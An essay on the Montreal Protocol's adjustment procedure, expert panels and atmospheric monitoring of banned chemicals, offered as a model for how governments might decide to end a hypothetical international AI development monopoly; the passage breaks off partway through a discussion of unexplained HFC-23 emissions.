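# Montreal Protocol adjustments as a model for deciding when an international AI monopoly ends

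## The ozone treaty and the idea of a single AI developer

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty under which governments limit, and in most cases end, the production and trade of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It has 198 parties, and in 2009 it became the first multilateral environmental agreement to reach universal ratification, according to *20 Questions and Answers* by the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that services the treaty. Meg Seki, the head of the Secretariat, said at the parties' November 2026 meeting that they had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, a figure the Secretariat later published.

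The 1987 text required far less than that. Governments closed the gap partly through an unusual procedure, known in the treaty as an adjustment. The Meeting of the Parties, a yearly assembly of all the member states, can tighten the controls on any chemical the treaty already lists. Its decision binds every party, including any that opposed it, without a new round of ratification. Expert panels report before the parties decide.

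If governments gave one international project the sole right to develop the most advanced AI, they would at some point have to decide whether to withdraw that right, whose evidence to use, and what vote to require. The ozone treaty is a reasonable place to look for a model because its parties have combined expert reports with binding decisions since 1990.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of the usual two. About 90 per cent of it lies in the stratosphere, which begins some 10 to 15 kilometres up. All the ozone in the atmosphere, spread evenly at ground level, would form a layer only about three millimetres thick. This small amount absorbs most of the Sun's UV-B radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and harms crops.

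Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are manufactured gases that were used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam. They suited these uses because they react with almost nothing, but this also makes them dangerous to the ozone layer. *How do emissions of halogen source gases lead to stratospheric ozone depletion?*, from the US ocean and atmosphere agency NOAA, explains how they destroy ozone. CFCs do not break down in the lower air and rain does not wash them out, so they build up until winds carry them into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there splits them and releases their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it in a further reaction, and can then attack another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before the air sinks back and rain removes the chlorine. Bromine, which comes from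 fire-fighting gases called halons and from the fumigant methyl bromide, destroys ozone in the same way but about 60 times more efficiently. Over Antarctica, reactions on the surface of very cold clouds greatly speed up the process in late winter and early spring, creating the ozone hole.

The ozone layer recovers slowly because CFC-11 lasts about 50 years in the atmosphere and CFC-12 about 100. Emissions of ozone-depleting substances peaked in 1987 and had fallen by almost 80 per cent by 2022, yet scientists do not expect stratospheric chlorine and bromine to return to their 1980 level over the middle latitudes until around 2066. The Antarctic hole of 2026 was still the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat reported in November 2026 that scientists attribute most of its size to an unusually strong ring of polar winds and still consider the recovery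 on track. Governments had to act on forecasts because, if they had waited for the full damage to appear, it would have lasted for decades.

### From cooperation to binding limits

Governments began with the *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985). Its parties promise to take "appropriate measures" against harm to the ozone layer, to cooperate in research and to share data. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) notes that they do not promise to use less of anything. The Convention also allows its parties to adopt protocols, which are further treaties under the Convention. The Montreal Protocol followed on 16 September 1987 and entered into force in 1989.

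The original Protocol required a 50 per cent cut in CFCs by 1998 and a freeze on halons, with developed countries acting first. In London in 1990, the parties agreed that developed countries would phase out the most damaging substances by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the CFC deadline forward to 1996. The treaty as signed would not have saved the ozone layer, and it worked because the parties kept tightening it. In the projections that the Ozone Secretariat presents, the measures of 1987 and 1990 only slow the growth of chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere, and a long-term decline first appears with the decisions of 1992.

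### What the parties count

Article 1 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) defines a controlled substance as a chemical listed in the treaty's annexes, whether pure or in a mixture. The definition covers CFC-12 in a cylinder but excludes chemicals inside finished products, such as the CFC-12 in a refrigerator's pipes.

Production means the amount a country makes, minus whatever it destroys by approved methods and minus whatever its industry uses up as feedstock, that is, as raw material for other chemicals. Recycled material does not count either. Consumption has a special sense:

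consumption = production + imports − exports

The Montreal Protocol's measure of consumption counts only new supply, so a household running an old refrigerator adds nothing to it. This is practical because officials can monitor a limited number of factories and border posts instead of millions of users.

Chemicals differ widely in how much they harm the ozone layer, so the treaty also weights each tonne by the chemical's ozone-depleting potential. CFC-11, the reference chemical, has a weight of 1.0. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex A* lists 0.8 for CFC-113 and 10.0 for halon-1301. A hypothetical country makes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in a year, turns 100 of them into other chemicals and destroys 50, so its production is 850 weighted tonnes. If it also exports 300 tonnes of CFC-11 to another party and imports 200 tonnes of CFC-113 (160 after weighting), its consumption is 850 + 160 − 300, or 710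 weighted tonnes. The treaty sets a separate limit for each group of chemicals, so the country could not offset excess CFCs by cutting halons.

Industry could use hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) as a temporary replacement for CFCs because they do the same jobs with far less damage to ozone. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex C* gives HCFC-22 a weight of only 0.055. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, puts the latest HCFC consumption of developing countries at 218,555 tonnes before weighting and 12,857 tonnes after (EIA, 2025). A third family, the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), contains no chlorine or bromine and does not deplete ozone, but HFCs are strong greenhouse gases. The parties added them to the treaty in 2016 and count them by their warming effect.

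These totals come from government reports, which can be wrong. From 2012 to 2018, the amount of CFC-11 in the air fell more slowly than it should have because someone was making it in violation of the treaty. Scientists could detect this because the gas mixes into the atmosphere, where they can measure it without relying on government reports.

### Article 5 parties

Developing countries had done little to cause the problem and had less money to solve it, so Article 5 of the Protocol gives them later deadlines. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, a developing country qualifies if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the original CFCs and halons when the treaty entered into force for it, or at any time after that until 1 January 1999. Qualifying countries could delay the early controls by ten years. Developed countries had to end CFC consumption by 1996, and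 Article 5 countries by 2010.

Article 5 parties also draw on the Multilateral Fund, which helps them pay to switch to other chemicals. At the November 2026 meeting, the parties agreed on US$695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years. EIA counts 147 Article 5 countries, about three quarters of the membership. The rest are called non-Article 5 parties, and the voting rules require a majority within each group.

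### Consent, and a vote that binds

Under ordinary treaty law, a state has only the obligations it has accepted. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a general code for treaties that is separate from the Vienna ozone convention, defines a party as a state "which has consented to be bound". States outside a treaty have no duties under it unless they accept them, and Article 35 requires this acceptance to be express and in writing (United Nations Treaty Series, 1980).

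Changes to a treaty normally work the same way. An amendment to the Montreal Protocol, such as one that adds a new chemical, binds only the states that ratify it. The 2016 Kigali Amendment, which added HFCs, is an example. Ten years later, 175 of the 198 parties had ratified it, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The amendment does not require the other 23 to cut HFCs.

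Adjustments depart from the rule that a treaty change binds only the states that consent to it. A party that votes against an adjustment and loses must still make the new cut unless it leaves the treaty. The state did consent to this procedure when it joined, which partly reconciles adjustments with the rule, but it did so without knowing what later majorities would want. By contrast, the 1985 Convention lets a party opt out of a new technical annex by giving notice within six months that it cannot approve the annex.

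An adjustment goes through five steps. Most of the rules are in one paragraph of the treaty, which the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2* reproduces.

1. Assessment. Three standing panels report to the parties, one on the science of the ozone layer, one on environmental effects, and one on technology and economics. The scientific panel issues a major report every four years, and the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) expected the next at the end of 2026.
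2. Proposal. A party puts a change forward, and the Secretariat sends it to all the others at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. Negotiation. Delegates work on the text at a preparatory session, the Open-ended Working Group, and again at the Meeting of the Parties.
4. Decision. The parties must make every effort to reach consensus, which means that no party formally objects. As a last resort they can vote. A proposal then needs two thirds of the votes, with a majority among Article 5 parties and another among the rest.
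5. Entry into force. The depositary, the official who keeps the treaty's records, notifies all parties, and the change binds them six months later unless the decision sets another date.

Because of the two waiting periods, at least a year normally passes between the day a proposal goes out and the day it becomes binding.

### An exclusive AI project and its end

An exclusive international AI project would be a single institution, jointly controlled by many governments, with the sole right to develop the most advanced AI. Exclusivity means both that right and the member states' ban on anyone else developing such AI, though the ban could exempt narrower systems. Researchers have proposed versions of such a project, arguing that competing developers have reason to hurry past dangers that a single, jointly controlled developer could take the time to address. None exists as of December 2026, so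 any account of how one would end is a design proposal without a track record.

The argument for the ban is also an argument for eventually ending it. If researchers learned to build such systems safely, the ban would lose its reason but would still deny everyone else the chance to build them and concentrate power in one institution. Those judging whether that point had come could have a stake in the answer, since the project's staff and its leading governments would gain from staying exclusive, while outside states and companies would gain from declaring the danger over. If every state could decide for itself, the most impatient one would end the ban for all, and if nobody had the authority to decide, exclusivity would continue. A founding agreement would therefore have to name a body that can certify that the conditions for ending exclusivity hold, and set a default rule for what happens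 if that body reaches no decision by a given date.

One candidate is a two-key procedure, in which a decision to end the developer's exclusivity would have to be supported by an expert assessment and approved by a vote of governments.

The ozone treaty requires its parties to consider expert assessments but gives the experts no veto. Under Article 2, the parties "may decide" on adjustments "based on the assessments" from the panels. An assessment therefore has to exist, and the parties have to start from it, but the provision does not require the panels to endorse a proposal or allow them to stop one. NOAA's *Twenty Questions and Answers About the Ozone Layer* (2023) describes the parties' actions as "informed by" the panels, which is about right. The parties can adopt a cut even if the experts consider it hard to achieve, and can decline to adopt one even if the experts consider it easy.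 An AI agreement could copy this arrangement or require its panel's consent. If the panel found that opening up AI development was unsafe but most governments wanted to go ahead, they could do so under the ozone rules but not if the panel's consent were required.

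## Which changes can be made by vote and which need ratification

The current text of Article 2(9)(a) of the Montreal Protocol allows the parties to make binding decisions without ratification on three matters: a chemical's ozone-depleting potential, its global warming potential, and the limits on its production and consumption. All three concern chemicals that the treaty already lists. The parties need an amendment to add or remove a chemical.

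### What the parties can change by adjustment

If the parties change a chemical's ozone-depleting potential, they change how much of a country's limit each tonne uses up.

For HFCs, the equivalent weights are global warming potentials, which compare the warming from a tonne of gas over 100 years with that from a tonne of carbon dioxide. The Canada Treaty Series' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on substances that deplete the ozone layer* (2019), which reprints the Kigali Amendment, gives the common refrigerant HFC-134a a value of 1,430, so an allowance of one million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent covers about 699 tonnes of it. If the parties raised the value by a tenth, the same allowance would cover about 636 tonnes. The reduction would be smaller if they also recalculated each country's baseline, the past consumption from which the treaty measures its cuts.

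The Kigali Amendment also counts an HCFC's global warming potential as zero if none is listed, until the parties supply a value by adjustment. Because a country's HFC baseline includes a share of its past HCFC consumption, a country that had used one of the unlisted HCFCs would get a smaller HFC allowance as long as the zero stood. In 2018 the parties set values for four HCFCs, according to IISD (2018), a research institute that covers environmental negotiations. They did so in a separate decision, not in that year's adjustment.

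Most adjustments have changed the limits themselves. Article 2(9) lets the parties decide the "scope, amount and timing" of a change, so they can lower a percentage, bring forward a date or alter the exceptions. In 1995, for example, they lowered a percentage in the formula for the HCFC cap from 3.1 to 2.8, as the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records.

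The parties cannot use an adjustment to change the adjustment procedure, so a majority cannot vote itself new powers over the states that disagree with it. In 1990 the parties used an amendment to rewrite the voting rule and create the Multilateral Fund (Ozone Secretariat, *The London Amendment (1990)*, 1990). They also used an amendment to add global warming potentials to Article 2(9)(a)'s list of what can be adjusted.

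### Adding or removing a chemical

Under Article 2(10), the parties add chemicals to the treaty's annexes or remove them through the amendment procedure of the 1985 Vienna Convention, which the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 9* sets out. An amendment requires the same six months' notice and search for consensus as an adjustment. If consensus fails, two thirds of the votes are enough to adopt an amendment to the Protocol, without separate majorities in the two groups of countries. The lower threshold makes sense because adopting an amendment does not yet bind anyone.

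An amendment normally enters into force 90 days after two thirds of the Protocol's parties, currently 132, have ratified it. It then applies only between the parties that ratified it, and each later party joins 90 days after its own ratification. An amendment can set a different threshold, as the Kigali Amendment did by requiring only 20 ratifications.

The original treaty came closer to letting the parties add chemicals by vote. Under Article 2(10)(b) of the 1987 *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, a decision to add a chemical was to "become effective" once two thirds of those voting had accepted it. This clause was hard to reconcile with the rest of the paragraph, which referred to the Vienna Convention's procedure, and that procedure requires ratification. It also lacked the phrase "binding on all Parties" used in the rule on adjustments. The parties deleted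 the clause in London in 1990.

The parties knew this procedure was slow. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision II/16*, from the same London meeting, recommended reviewing the Vienna Convention's rules to speed up amendments. In 1999 the parties resolved to keep looking for a faster way to add chemicals, and in 2001, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIII/6*, they asked for a survey of how other treaties do it, but adding a new chemical still requires an amendment.

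### Whether an adjustment can loosen a control

Article 2(9) leaves some doubt about whether the parties can use it to relax a limit. It refers to "adjustments and reductions", and "adjustments" would add little if every adjustment had to be a reduction. But the preamble makes the elimination of ozone-depleting chemicals the treaty's ultimate objective, and Article 2(11) allows any party to take stricter measures than the controls require but does not similarly allow weaker ones.

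The 1987 Protocol made its 50 per cent cut in CFCs harder to cancel than to deepen. The cut was to apply "unless the Parties decide otherwise", which required two thirds of the votes, from parties that together accounted for at least two thirds of CFC consumption. An ordinary adjustment, such as a deeper cut, also needed two thirds of the votes, but those parties had to account for only half of the consumption of controlled chemicals. The parties later replaced the paragraph containing the special rule, and Article 2(9) now has the same voting rule for every adjustment.

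In 2018 the parties widened the exemptions from the HCFC phase-out by adjustment, which needs no ratification. Developed countries were due to end HCFC consumption in 2020, apart from a small allowance for servicing existing refrigerators and air conditioners. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), an expert body on substitutes, found that these countries would still need HCFCs for servicing fire-protection equipment, for laboratory work and for a few niche applications. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/2* cites this finding and adopts the change expressly under Article 2(9).

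The new text, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed by the Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties*, adds three permitted uses: servicing existing fire-protection equipment, solvents for making rocket engines, and medical aerosols for treating burns. Developing countries get the same exceptions when their phase-out date arrives in 2030. These additions widened the uses of the servicing allowance without increasing its size. Another clause allows the parties to permit whatever production or consumption is necessary for uses they agree are essential. The changes took effect on 21 June 2019, about seven months after the meeting.

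An adjustment can therefore loosen a control, but the precedent is modest because the uses were small and the treaty's own experts had identified the need. The parties also encouraged work on alternatives for the rocket and burn uses and asked TEAP to report in 2023 and 2027. Article 2(9) does not clearly stop two thirds of the parties from bringing back large-scale production of a banned chemical against the wishes of the rest, but they have never tried.

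### HFCs, a chemical family outside the list

HFCs spread as replacements for CFCs and HCFCs, and by 2016 their consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year. The parties could not vote to limit them because the treaty did not list them. *10 Years After Kigali* (Kaur, Doniger and colleagues, 2026) describes the US environmental group NRDC as among the first to suggest an amendment, in 2008. Micronesia and Mauritius made the first formal proposal in 2009.

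Opponents could object that an ozone treaty should not regulate gases that do not harm ozone. The UN climate convention already dealt with HFC emissions through voluntary measures, and its legal experts resisted what they saw as a takeover. Supporters replied that the two treaties would complement each other, since the Protocol would limit production and the climate convention would still cover emissions. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) summarises their legal argument. The Vienna Convention obliges its parties to protect health and the environment from adverse effects, including changes in the climate that affect the ozone layer.

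Hot countries with a growing demand for air conditioning hesitated for more practical reasons: they were unsure whether the substitutes would work in extreme heat and who would pay for them. In September 2016 a group of donor governments and foundations offered $80 million to help reluctant countries start early. Delegates reached agreement in Kigali on the morning of 15 October, after seven years of negotiation and a final all-night session.

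The schedule the parties adopted has four tracks. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVIII/2* lists the countries that received special terms. Each percentage in the table is the share of its own baseline that a country may still consume.

| Countries | First limit | Final limit |
|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 90% from 2019 | 15% from 2036 |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | 95% from 2020 | 15% from 2036 |
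| Most Article 5 parties | 100% from 2024 | 20% from 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states | 100% from 2028 | 15% from 2047 |

Besides four extra years, India and the others in the last row received a later baseline, which gives a country with rising consumption a higher starting point. Their baseline uses HFC consumption in 2024 to 2026, while most developing countries use 2020 to 2022. The amendment also allows an exemption for countries with very high temperatures. By the end of 2025 no country had made full use of it, according to *Looking back on 2025*, a review by the International Institute of Refrigeration. Either the fear about substitutes was exaggerated or it is too early to tell, since the first limits for developing countries date only from 2024.

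The amendment entered into force on 1 January 2019. Kaur and colleagues note that the United States, China and India have all ratified it. On 18 November 2026, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) put the total at 176 parties, with 22 yet to ratify. The Ozone Secretariat had hoped for universal ratification by that month's meeting. The 22 include five of the 15 countries that obtained later dates: Iran, Iraq, Qatar, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. The concessions helped to produce a consensus, but they could not guarantee that governments would ratify the amendment.

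The last ratifications of an amendment to this treaty normally take a long time. The parties adopted the Beijing Amendment in 1999, and 192 of them had ratified it by October 2013, according to the *Decisions adopted by the Twenty-Fifth Meeting of the Parties*. The states that have ratified the HFC controls contain over 92 per cent of the world's population, so the delay there matters less than the number of absentees suggests. The remaining states will face pressure from 2033, when parties must stop trading HFCs with states that have not accepted the controls, though the parties can exempt a state that they find to be complying anyway.

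HCFCs had been on the list for years when the parties decided in September 2007 to speed up their phase-out. Micronesia had helped start that campaign too, which succeeded within about six months. The new dates applied to every party with HCFC obligations, without ratification. Procedure explains only part of the gap between those six months and the seventeen years of negotiation and ratification for HFCs, because HFCs also raised a dispute about the treaty's purpose. But even after the parties settled that dispute in 2016, they had to wait for each state to ratify.

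The parties will not need to repeat this to tighten the HFC limits, because HFCs are now on the list and the Kigali Amendment makes the developing countries' dates "subject to any adjustments" under Article 2(9). An adjustment would presumably apply only to the states that have accepted HFC controls, because the others have no HFC limits to adjust. The parties have not yet used this power. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists no adjustments after 2018, and the Secretariat reported no change to the HFC schedule among the outcomes of the November 2026 meeting.

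### Putting the end of exclusivity on the list

Under the Montreal Protocol, governments have accepted binding votes on a short list of matters that they could read before joining. Early members knew, for example, that the votes would be about CFCs and halons. The parties kept their right to refuse the addition of new chemicals, even though they had spent years discussing the delay that this right causes.

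An AI agreement that copied this division too literally would require ratification to end the monopoly. Under Article 2(10), the parties need an amendment to remove a chemical from the list of controlled substances. Lifting the ban on other AI developers is more like that step than like a change of dates. An amendment would end the ban only for the states that ratified it.

Ratification is arguably a safeguard because it slows down a decision that may be impossible to reverse, but it would be a poor one if the threshold were low. Twenty ratifications were enough to bring the Kigali Amendment into force. If twenty states with strong AI industries left the ban, exclusivity would be over in practice, whatever the remaining members thought.

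The founding agreement could instead make the end of exclusivity one of the few matters that governments can decide by binding vote. Each government would accept that possibility when it ratified the agreement, so the decision would not need a second round of ratification. The agreement could exclude the voting rule and the project's powers from such votes, so that a majority could lift the ban on other developers but could not extend the project's authority the same way.

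A list of this kind limits the majority only if its terms are clear. The Protocol's annexes name specific molecules, such as CFC-12, which a vote cannot redefine. "The most advanced AI" has no natural boundary, so if the parties could redefine it by vote, they could extend the ban to systems that no state had in mind when it joined. The agreement would therefore need either a fixed definition or firm limits on how far a vote could change it.

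## The expert assessment: who writes it and what it may say

Adjustments start from an expert assessment, and Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol sets the timetable. Starting in 1990, the parties must assess the treaty's controls at least every four years, using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each assessment, they convene panels of experts and decide the panels' membership and terms of reference. The panels then have a year to report. The Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Primer* reproduces this wording, under which the parties themselves make the assessment, working from the experts' conclusions.

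The first Meeting of the Parties endorsed the panels in 1989. The Scientific Assessment Panel draws on hundreds of scientists and reports on the state of the ozone layer and the gases that affect it. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies how extra ultraviolet light affects people and ecosystems. A technical panel and an economic panel merged in 1990 to form the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), which reports on whether industry can do without a chemical, at what cost and how soon. TEAP's work is the most open to challenge, because a government that accepts the science can still object that its factories have no substitute.

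The panels' assessments must come at least every four years, and the parties ask for much more in between. The Ozone Secretariat lists 23 requests to TEAP for 2026, though some apply only if new information turns up. The panels will combine their 2026 assessments into a synthesis for the parties' meeting in 2027.

### How TEAP works

TEAP's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026) lists 22 TEAP members as of September 2026, ten of them from Article 5 parties. Under TEAP are five technical options committees, which cover foams, fire suppression, methyl bromide, medical and chemical uses, and refrigeration and air conditioning. The committees' co-chairs are also members of TEAP. TEAP can set up a task force to answer a question quickly, and a task force normally lasts no more than a year. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin puts the total at more than 150 experts, all volunteers.

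Governments choose the members of TEAP. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8*, the rules that the parties adopted in 2012, only a government can nominate someone to TEAP. The Meeting of the Parties appoints members for up to four years and can reappoint them. The parties had less control under the earlier rules, which the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V* preserves, because nominations went first to TEAP, which then recommended candidates to the parties. Governments also have less control over ordinary committee members, because the committee's co-chairs appoint them after consulting TEAP and the expert's government.

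Members serve as individuals and may not take instructions from governments, companies or campaign groups. A current representative of a party cannot serve, although a government employee can. These rules protect members' independence during a term but do less to protect their reappointment. A government that dislikes an expert's findings can decline to renominate the expert without having to explain why. The terms of nine members, including two of the three co-chairs, expire at the end of 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Eighth* (2026).

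The experts meet in private and keep their drafts confidential. Outsiders can send in information beforehand and comment on a report afterwards. Each committee works by consensus, but one dissenter cannot hold up a report, because the report must also reflect minority views. TEAP reviews the reports before they go to the parties. It can attach comments, but it can change the text only to make corrections that the committee's co-chairs accept.

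The parties changed this structure in November 2026. Governments had disagreed for several years over the Medical and Chemicals committee, whose 40 or so members handle subjects as different as asthma inhalers and chemical plants. TEAP wanted two formal subcommittees, while the United Kingdom and the European Union preferred two separate committees. When the United States pressed TEAP in July about how it had consulted the committees, TEAP admitted that asking them whether they should be restructured may have introduced bias. The Ozone Secretariat reports that the parties agreed to restructure the Medical and Chemicals committee and to let the methyl bromide and foams committees report every two years unless the parties need something sooner. They also cut back some in-person meetings. These changes save resources for a body with a growing workload and little money, but they do not change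 the rules on appointments and conflicts of interest.

### Experts from industry

The parties have set a target of about half the seats for developing countries, but they have no target for industry's share. The Medical and Chemicals committee, for example, lists 39 members, of whom 11 work for manufacturers of chemicals, propellants or medicines, including Chemours, AGC, AstraZeneca and GlaxoSmithKline. Another 15 are independent experts or work for small consultancies, eight come from universities and hospitals, and five come from government bodies and research institutes.

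Manufacturers therefore employ a little over a quarter of this committee. Industry's influence could be greater, because an independent expert may have spent a career at a chemical company or may now advise one. Experts whose employers support them also have an advantage, because the Secretariat normally pays travel costs only for members from Article 5 countries. The others must rely on a government, a company or their own savings.

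Decision XXIV/8 does not bar such people. It defines a conflict of interest as a current interest that a reasonable person would think significantly impairs a member's objectivity or gives somebody an unfair advantage. The definition covers the interests of a member's partner and dependants but excludes strong opinions and past interests that can no longer affect the member's work. Members must declare their patents, shares, jobs and sources of funding every year and report any important change within 30 days. A member can withhold a commercial secret but must then stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics.

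If a conflict of interest comes to light, the member and the co-chairs first try to settle it. They can consult an advisory body of three government delegates: the president of the Meeting of the Parties and the two co-chairs of its preparatory working group. If that fails, TEAP can ask for an outside mediator. As a last resort, three quarters of the other TEAP members can vote to recuse the member, either from the decision alone or from the discussion as well. On a panel of 22, that means 16 of the remaining 21. Yet dismissing a member altogether takes only a two-thirds vote, or 15 of 22. The older code of conduct required members to disclose their interests every year, but it had no procedure for keeping someone out of a particular discussion.

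The case for industry experts is that companies hold much of the knowledge TEAP needs. An official or a professor usually has to ask the engineer who runs a refrigerator plant what it costs to convert the line. Companies also find it harder to dismiss a finding that a substitute works when their competitors' engineers have signed it. *Importance of the Teap in Technology Cooperation* (Rand and Singh, 1998) credits TEAP's success in spreading new technology partly to its choice of the best technical experts and partly to a mix of specialities and countries that kept it objective.

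The obvious objection is that companies have a stake in the answer. A firm that still sells the old chemical benefits if the committee finds that substitutes are not ready, while a firm with a patent on the replacement benefits if it finds that they are. When such firms sit on the same committee, each has a reason to challenge the other's claims. This check fails when all the companies want the same answer. For example, makers of fluorinated refrigerants compete with one another, but all of them would lose if governments moved straight to ammonia or carbon dioxide.

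A disagreement in July 2026 shows how hard this is to judge from outside. Several governments are considering broad restrictions on PFAS, a large family of persistent fluorinated chemicals that, by some definitions, includes many substitutes for ozone-depleting substances. TEAP warned the parties that broad rules could make these substitutes scarce, and argued for more consistent regulation that accounts for differences between individual chemicals. When the European Union questioned it about this, TEAP replied that it is always "policy neutral". The advice may be right, but manufacturers would also welcome it, and a reader has no good way to tell whether it reflects technical knowledge or the interests of the people who have that knowledge.

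### What a report obliges the parties to do

Under its terms of reference, TEAP "does not evaluate policy issues and does not recommend policy". It also may not judge the merits of a country's plans or regulations. In practice, its committees often write that the parties "may wish to consider" a step. In 2026 the Medical and Chemicals committee used this wording for a new method of destroying waste chemicals with a steam plasma arc, and the parties approved it in November.

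The 2012 rules do let TEAP make recommendations when the parties specifically ask for them. The parties ask for them on exemptions, so TEAP reviews each request to keep using a banned chemical and recommends what to grant. Its recommendations on methyl bromide led to its most serious dispute with a government. For adjustments, the parties normally ask what is feasible and what it would cost, then decide the timetable themselves.

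Article 2 gives the panels a limited role, and neither Article 6 nor the terms of reference expands it, so the panels cannot block or force a decision. The 2026 negotiations over the Multilateral Fund show how far the parties can depart from an estimate. Those negotiations concerned funding rather than an adjustment, but the experts and the parties had the same roles. TEAP first calculated that developing countries would need between $1.282 billion and $1.755 billion for 2027 to 2029. At the July session, the United States called TEAP's scenarios "maximalist", and Australia argued that the previous round of funding had far exceeded what countries needed. TEAP acknowledged that it had been optimistic in assuming that 19 developing countries would ratify the Kigali Amendment. Delegates then asked TEAP for a list of further calculations. allAfrica reported that the revised range was $1.230 billion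 to $1.692 billion.

The parties agreed on $695 million, a little over half of the lower figure. Almost half of the $695 million was unspent money, so the donors had some reason to suspect that the estimates were too high. Developing countries could reply that TEAP had calculated what they needed to meet their obligations, and that spending slowly at first did not reduce that amount.

### How accurate the panels have been

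In 1989, the panel for the first technology assessment had to tell governments how far they could go beyond the original 50 per cent cut in CFCs. It concluded that cutting the five CFCs then under control by at least 95 per cent by 2000 was technically feasible. Developed countries made that cut by 1996, four years early.

The panel was right that a near-total phase-out was possible, and if anything too cautious about the date. Electronics companies, for instance, had washed circuit boards with CFC-113 and expected trouble replacing it. Many found they could clean with water, or change the soldering process so the boards needed no cleaning. The Canadian telephone-equipment maker Northern Telecom had stopped using the solvent by early 1992. Other uses took longer to end, and developed countries went on allowing CFCs in some asthma inhalers for more than a decade after the general ban.

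The 1989 assessment probably helped bring about the result that confirmed it. A credible finding that a cut is feasible makes it easier for governments to set a deadline, and a deadline gives companies a reason to find substitutes. The assessment therefore should not be scored like a weather forecast, which has no effect on the weather.

Halons show that substitutes don't always arrive on time. Developed countries stopped producing halons for most purposes at the start of 1994, and users have relied on recycled stocks since then. Civil aircraft still depend on halon-1301 to put out fires in engines and cargo holds. In July 2026, the fire committee told the parties that stocks would run out around 2035, give or take four years, but that aircraft designs now in production would need the gas for at least another 50 years. The parties then closed the item without deciding whether to return to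 it in 2027.

The accuracy of such an estimate depends on its data, most of which companies and governments supply. TEAP can question a figure, but it has no power to enter a factory and check it.

### Sampling the air

Scientists can check total emissions from air samples, and the country that released the gas has no say in it. Few treaties have such a check, and an AI agreement would need a substitute.

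The principle is simple bookkeeping. Scientists measure how much of a gas the air contains and know roughly how fast it breaks down, so they can work out how much somebody must have added:

emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount lost to natural breakdown

Suppose the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes of a gas that lasts 50 years on average. About 100,000 tonnes break down each year. If the total falls by only 40,000 tonnes, new emissions must have added 60,000. Old refrigerators and foam keep leaking long after a ban, so some emissions are normal. A rise in emissions after production has supposedly ended is harder to explain.

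To find the source of a gas, scientists use stations downwind of industrial regions. The instruments record short peaks when the wind arrives from a place that is emitting the gas, and weather models trace the air back to its origin. This works only where a station is within reach of the emissions.

This is how scientists detected the illegal production of CFC-11. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues announced that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012. Their data suggested that the source was in eastern Asia but could not locate it more precisely. EIA investigators then approached foam manufacturers in China, and 18 companies in ten provinces confirmed that they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. A year later another team used stations in South Korea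 and Japan to trace a large part of the increase, some 7,000 tonnes a year, to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

The parties asked their panels to investigate, and a TEAP task force reported that new production for insulating foam was the most likely explanation (TEAP, 2019). Meanwhile, the Chinese government inspected factories, closed illegal plants and promised better monitoring. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their level before the increase, and emissions from eastern China also fell sharply.

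The violation ended within about two years of the first announcement, without a vote or a formal penalty. That is impressive, but it took more than the panels' regular work. The emissions had continued for about five years before anyone reported them, and the investigation also relied on a campaign group willing to telephone factories and two stations that happened to be downwind. Because CFC-11 was already illegal in China, the government could act against the producers without admitting fault in its own policy.

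### The missing HFC-23

HFC-23 has been harder to deal with. It is mostly an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, which companies may still produce as a raw material for plastics and other chemicals. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide. It lasts more than 200 years in the air, so very little breaks down in any one year, and scientists can estimate emissions almost directly from the rise in its atmospheric concentration.

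In September 2026 TEAP compared these estimates with everything it could find in the official data and in its own calculations.

| HFC-23, recent annual figures | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| By-product emissions that governments reported for 2024 | 1,003 |
| TEAP's estimate for other known industrial sources | 500–2,500 |
| Total from known sources | 1,500–3,500 |
| Emissions calculated from air samples, 2022 to 2024 | 14,000 ± 1,000 |

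Some 10,000 tonnes a year are unaccounted for, with the warming effect of roughly 150 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. TEAP examined possible overlooked sources and found that even combined they could not explain the gap. Reactions in the atmosphere produce less than about 200 tonnes a year, and measurement error is too small to explain the rest.

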